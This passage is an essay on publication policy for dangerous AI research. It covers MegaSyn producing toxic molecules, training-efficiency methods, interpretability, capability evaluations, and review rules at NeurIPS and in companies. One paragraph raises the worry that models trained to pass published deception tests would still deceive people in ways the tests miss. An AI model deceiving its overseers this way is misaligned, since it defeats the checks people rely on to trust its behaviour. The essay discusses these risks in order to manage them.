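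#### Toxic molecules

In 2021 two researchers altered MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it. Anderljung and Hazell report that within a few hours the program, running on an old laptop, had produced more than 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. An attack with such a molecule could cause severe harm, and defence is difficult because the attack could happen almost anywhere.

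The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a skilled attacker could build something similar. Withholding the altered program would stop only attackers who couldn't build their own. An attacker would also have to make the chemical. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that controls on ingredients and checks on orders to chemical manufacturers are probably more important than restrictions on the AI system.

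Withholding the dangerous details does very little harm. Drug companies and chemical suppliers can act on the warning without seeing the molecules, and scientists working on antidotes could apply for access to them. The withheld details would not bring AGI noticeably closer.

#### A cheaper way to train models

A method that makes all training 1.5 times as efficient helps fraudsters and hospitals in roughly the same proportion. The Targetedness Ratio of withholding it is therefore about 1, and the product equals the Value Ratio. On the misuse test, withholding the method would be worthwhile only if AI as a whole did more harm than good. Similarly, NeurIPS (2022), a leading machine-learning conference, told authors to mention that a better image generator could produce deepfakes, but not that a generic training algorithm could help people train such generators faster.

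On the AGI test, the decision depends on how large the saving is and who already has the method. By the earlier calculation, a 1.5-fold saving would bring AGI forward by at most about 55 days, and by much less if the leading laboratories probably know the method. That is a weak reason to keep one routine improvement from everyone else. On the same assumptions, a tenfold saving could bring AGI forward by about ten months, which is a serious reason to withhold it for anyone who accepts the argument for AGI-level risk. Vetted access would help little against rival laboratories.

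#### An interpretability method

Mechanistic interpretability is safety research, but publishing it could also advance AI capabilities. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan worried that interpretability researchers might discover a better model design, inspire someone else to do so, or give developers tools for testing changes faster.

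At the time, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. But two capabilities papers had drawn on Anthropic's study of induction heads, the parts of a transformer that help continue a pattern from earlier in the text. One of the papers introduced H3, a design for processing long texts. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work for a transformer's usual attention mechanism, but only slightly more than doubles it for H3. As far as researchers discussing the case in 2023 knew, H3 had not improved the best models.

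*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a later defence of the field, credits long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models. This is evidence that interpretability is useful, but that usefulness also makes it more worrying under the AGI test. Hobbhahn and Chan expected the benefits for safety and for capabilities to grow together. They also thought that a few findings would account for most of the effect, so five harmless publications would be weak evidence that a sixth would be harmless.

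They recommended sharing the riskiest work with a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered basic insights into how networks work riskier than methods for detecting something inside a model. The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much secrecy was wise. Ideally, Nate Soares wanted interpretability researchers to share freely with each other but not with the wider world. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy because he wanted a large and thriving field.

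Private sharing is also hard to organise. One commenter who favoured it could suggest nothing better than keeping results within a single research group, which would exclude independent researchers. It is more practical to start with Nanda's own question of whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. If not, it should usually be published.

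#### Measuring a dangerous capability

Suppose researchers test a public model and find that it can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Officials need to know the result, and the developer needs enough detail to add protections. But publishing the result would also show criminals which model to use. The researchers should first tell the developer and the relevant officials, give them a fixed time to act, and then publish the test score. If the model has open weights, nobody can withdraw it, so officials would have to use that time to strengthen other defences.

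Test questions can be worth withholding because the answers might help an attacker and few readers need them. The risks from AGI are another reason to keep some tests private. Hobbhahn and Chan feared that developers would train models to pass published tests for deception, and that the models would still deceive people in ways the tests did not cover. A model's score is safer to publish because it contains no method that would help a rival catch up.

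### Who should decide?

Authors understand their result best, but their careers depend on publishing. If each group decides alone, a single group that underestimates the risk can publish what the others would withhold, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. An employer can compare the result with unpublished work and consult its security staff, but may withhold whatever is commercially valuable. Conference reviewers usually have less at stake, but a paper may already be online before they see it, since NeurIPS allows preprints.

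A journal can hold a paper while defenders prepare, and can arrange vetted access to the details, as *Science* did with the protein designs. A government may know from its intelligence services what attackers can already do, but it has limited legal powers over publication and interests of its own. It makes sense for authors and employers to assess risk when a project begins, and to send doubtful cases to an outside board that includes people who would gain nothing from publication or secrecy.

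The board should consider more than single papers. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that the field should also be ready to assess whole strands of research. For instance, work on a robotic soldier and work on a system that impersonates people on dating sites may differ in how much they help attackers relative to defenders. Assessing a strand would also reveal serious risks that build up across many small papers.

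#### Conference rules in 2026

Existing reviews are much less demanding than that. In 2020 NeurIPS required a broader impact statement with every paper. Its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) now requires a checklist, and authors may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS rejects research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal. Authors who release models with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, and those who expose a security flaw should follow responsible disclosure procedures.

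Authors who submit to NeurIPS should supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, which could be difficult if they withhold the crucial part of a method. The NeurIPS code of ethics lists eight areas of particular concern, including security and discrimination, but does not mention AGI or loss of control. In practice, the conference considers something like the misuse test and leaves out the AGI test.

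In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says they mainly read papers the programme committee has flagged. They advise on risks and suggest changes, but the committee decides. It rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. Ethics review therefore depends largely on someone noticing the problem, and the checklist may not help much. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) answered the checklist's question about societal impact with one sentence, which stated that the work had none.

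Security researchers have more experience with dangerous findings, but their conferences' rules on misuse are not much stricter. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) compared the 2026 requirements of six security conferences. All six can reject a paper for breaking their ethics rules, but none requires every author to discuss misuse, and only two ask for this in some circumstances. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) cites research showing that ethical decisions in the field often rest on "researchers' instincts", earlier papers and personal experience. It also describes a 2024 proposal for federated review boards that would consider a project's ethics early.

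#### Rules inside companies

Less is public about how companies decide what to withhold. Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers, for instance, because researchers described it to the Financial Times.

Companies have written more about access to models. Shah and colleagues want Google DeepMind to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk of misuse is tolerably low, before deploying a model. The evidence would include tests on tasks closely related to the abilities needed for severe harm. If the model could do those tasks, the company could limit its dangerous abilities to vetted users and particular uses.

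A laboratory could prepare a similar case for a risky paper by giving the draft to volunteers under controlled conditions and testing whether they did better on harmless substitute tasks than volunteers without it. The result would be better evidence about misuse than the researchers' opinion. No equivalent experiment exists for measuring a paper's effect on when AGI arrives.

### Can researchers predict the consequences?

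Critics of case-by-case review argue that researchers are bad at predicting consequences. The transformer supports their argument, since nobody could have learned its full importance from the original translation tests. Anderljung and Hazell also accept that the uses of large general-purpose models are hard to foresee.

Even fairly good reviewers will make many mistakes if dangerous papers are rare. Suppose a conference receives 30,000 papers, of which 30 are dangerous. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones would catch 24 dangerous papers and flag about 1,500 harmless ones. If the conference suppressed every flagged paper, it would suppress about 62 harmless papers for each dangerous one.

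If a flag leads only to a second review lasting a couple of weeks, those mistakes do much less harm. Reviewers can also limit themselves to questions they have some chance of answering. They can tell whether a paper contains a working attack more easily than they can predict what the field will do with a new design in five years, so review is more reliable for misuse than for AGI. People who fear AGI could respond by withholding whole categories of research on training methods, but this would also withhold a great deal of harmless work.

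### Does a warning attract the wrong people?

Announcing that a result is too dangerous to publish may draw criminals' attention to it. After OpenAI warned about GPT-2, people on some of the forums it monitored discussed using the model for spam. Rival laboratories would take even more interest if a competitor announced that it was withholding a way to cut training costs tenfold.

Reviewers can reduce this danger by keeping their concerns confidential. NeurIPS does not publicly label papers flagged for ethics review, and it lets authors whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their work. Anderljung and Hazell note that some protections work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras catch fewer people when drivers know where the cameras are.

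If nobody announces that a result exists, outsiders can't ask whether it was hidden for safety or profit. An outside board could keep a confidential record of each withheld result, the reason for withholding it and a date for reconsidering the decision. The board could publish the number of cases each year, and publish the reasons once they would no longer reveal anything dangerous. Researchers would eventually get credit for harmless papers, and companies would find it harder to describe an ordinary trade secret as a safety measure.
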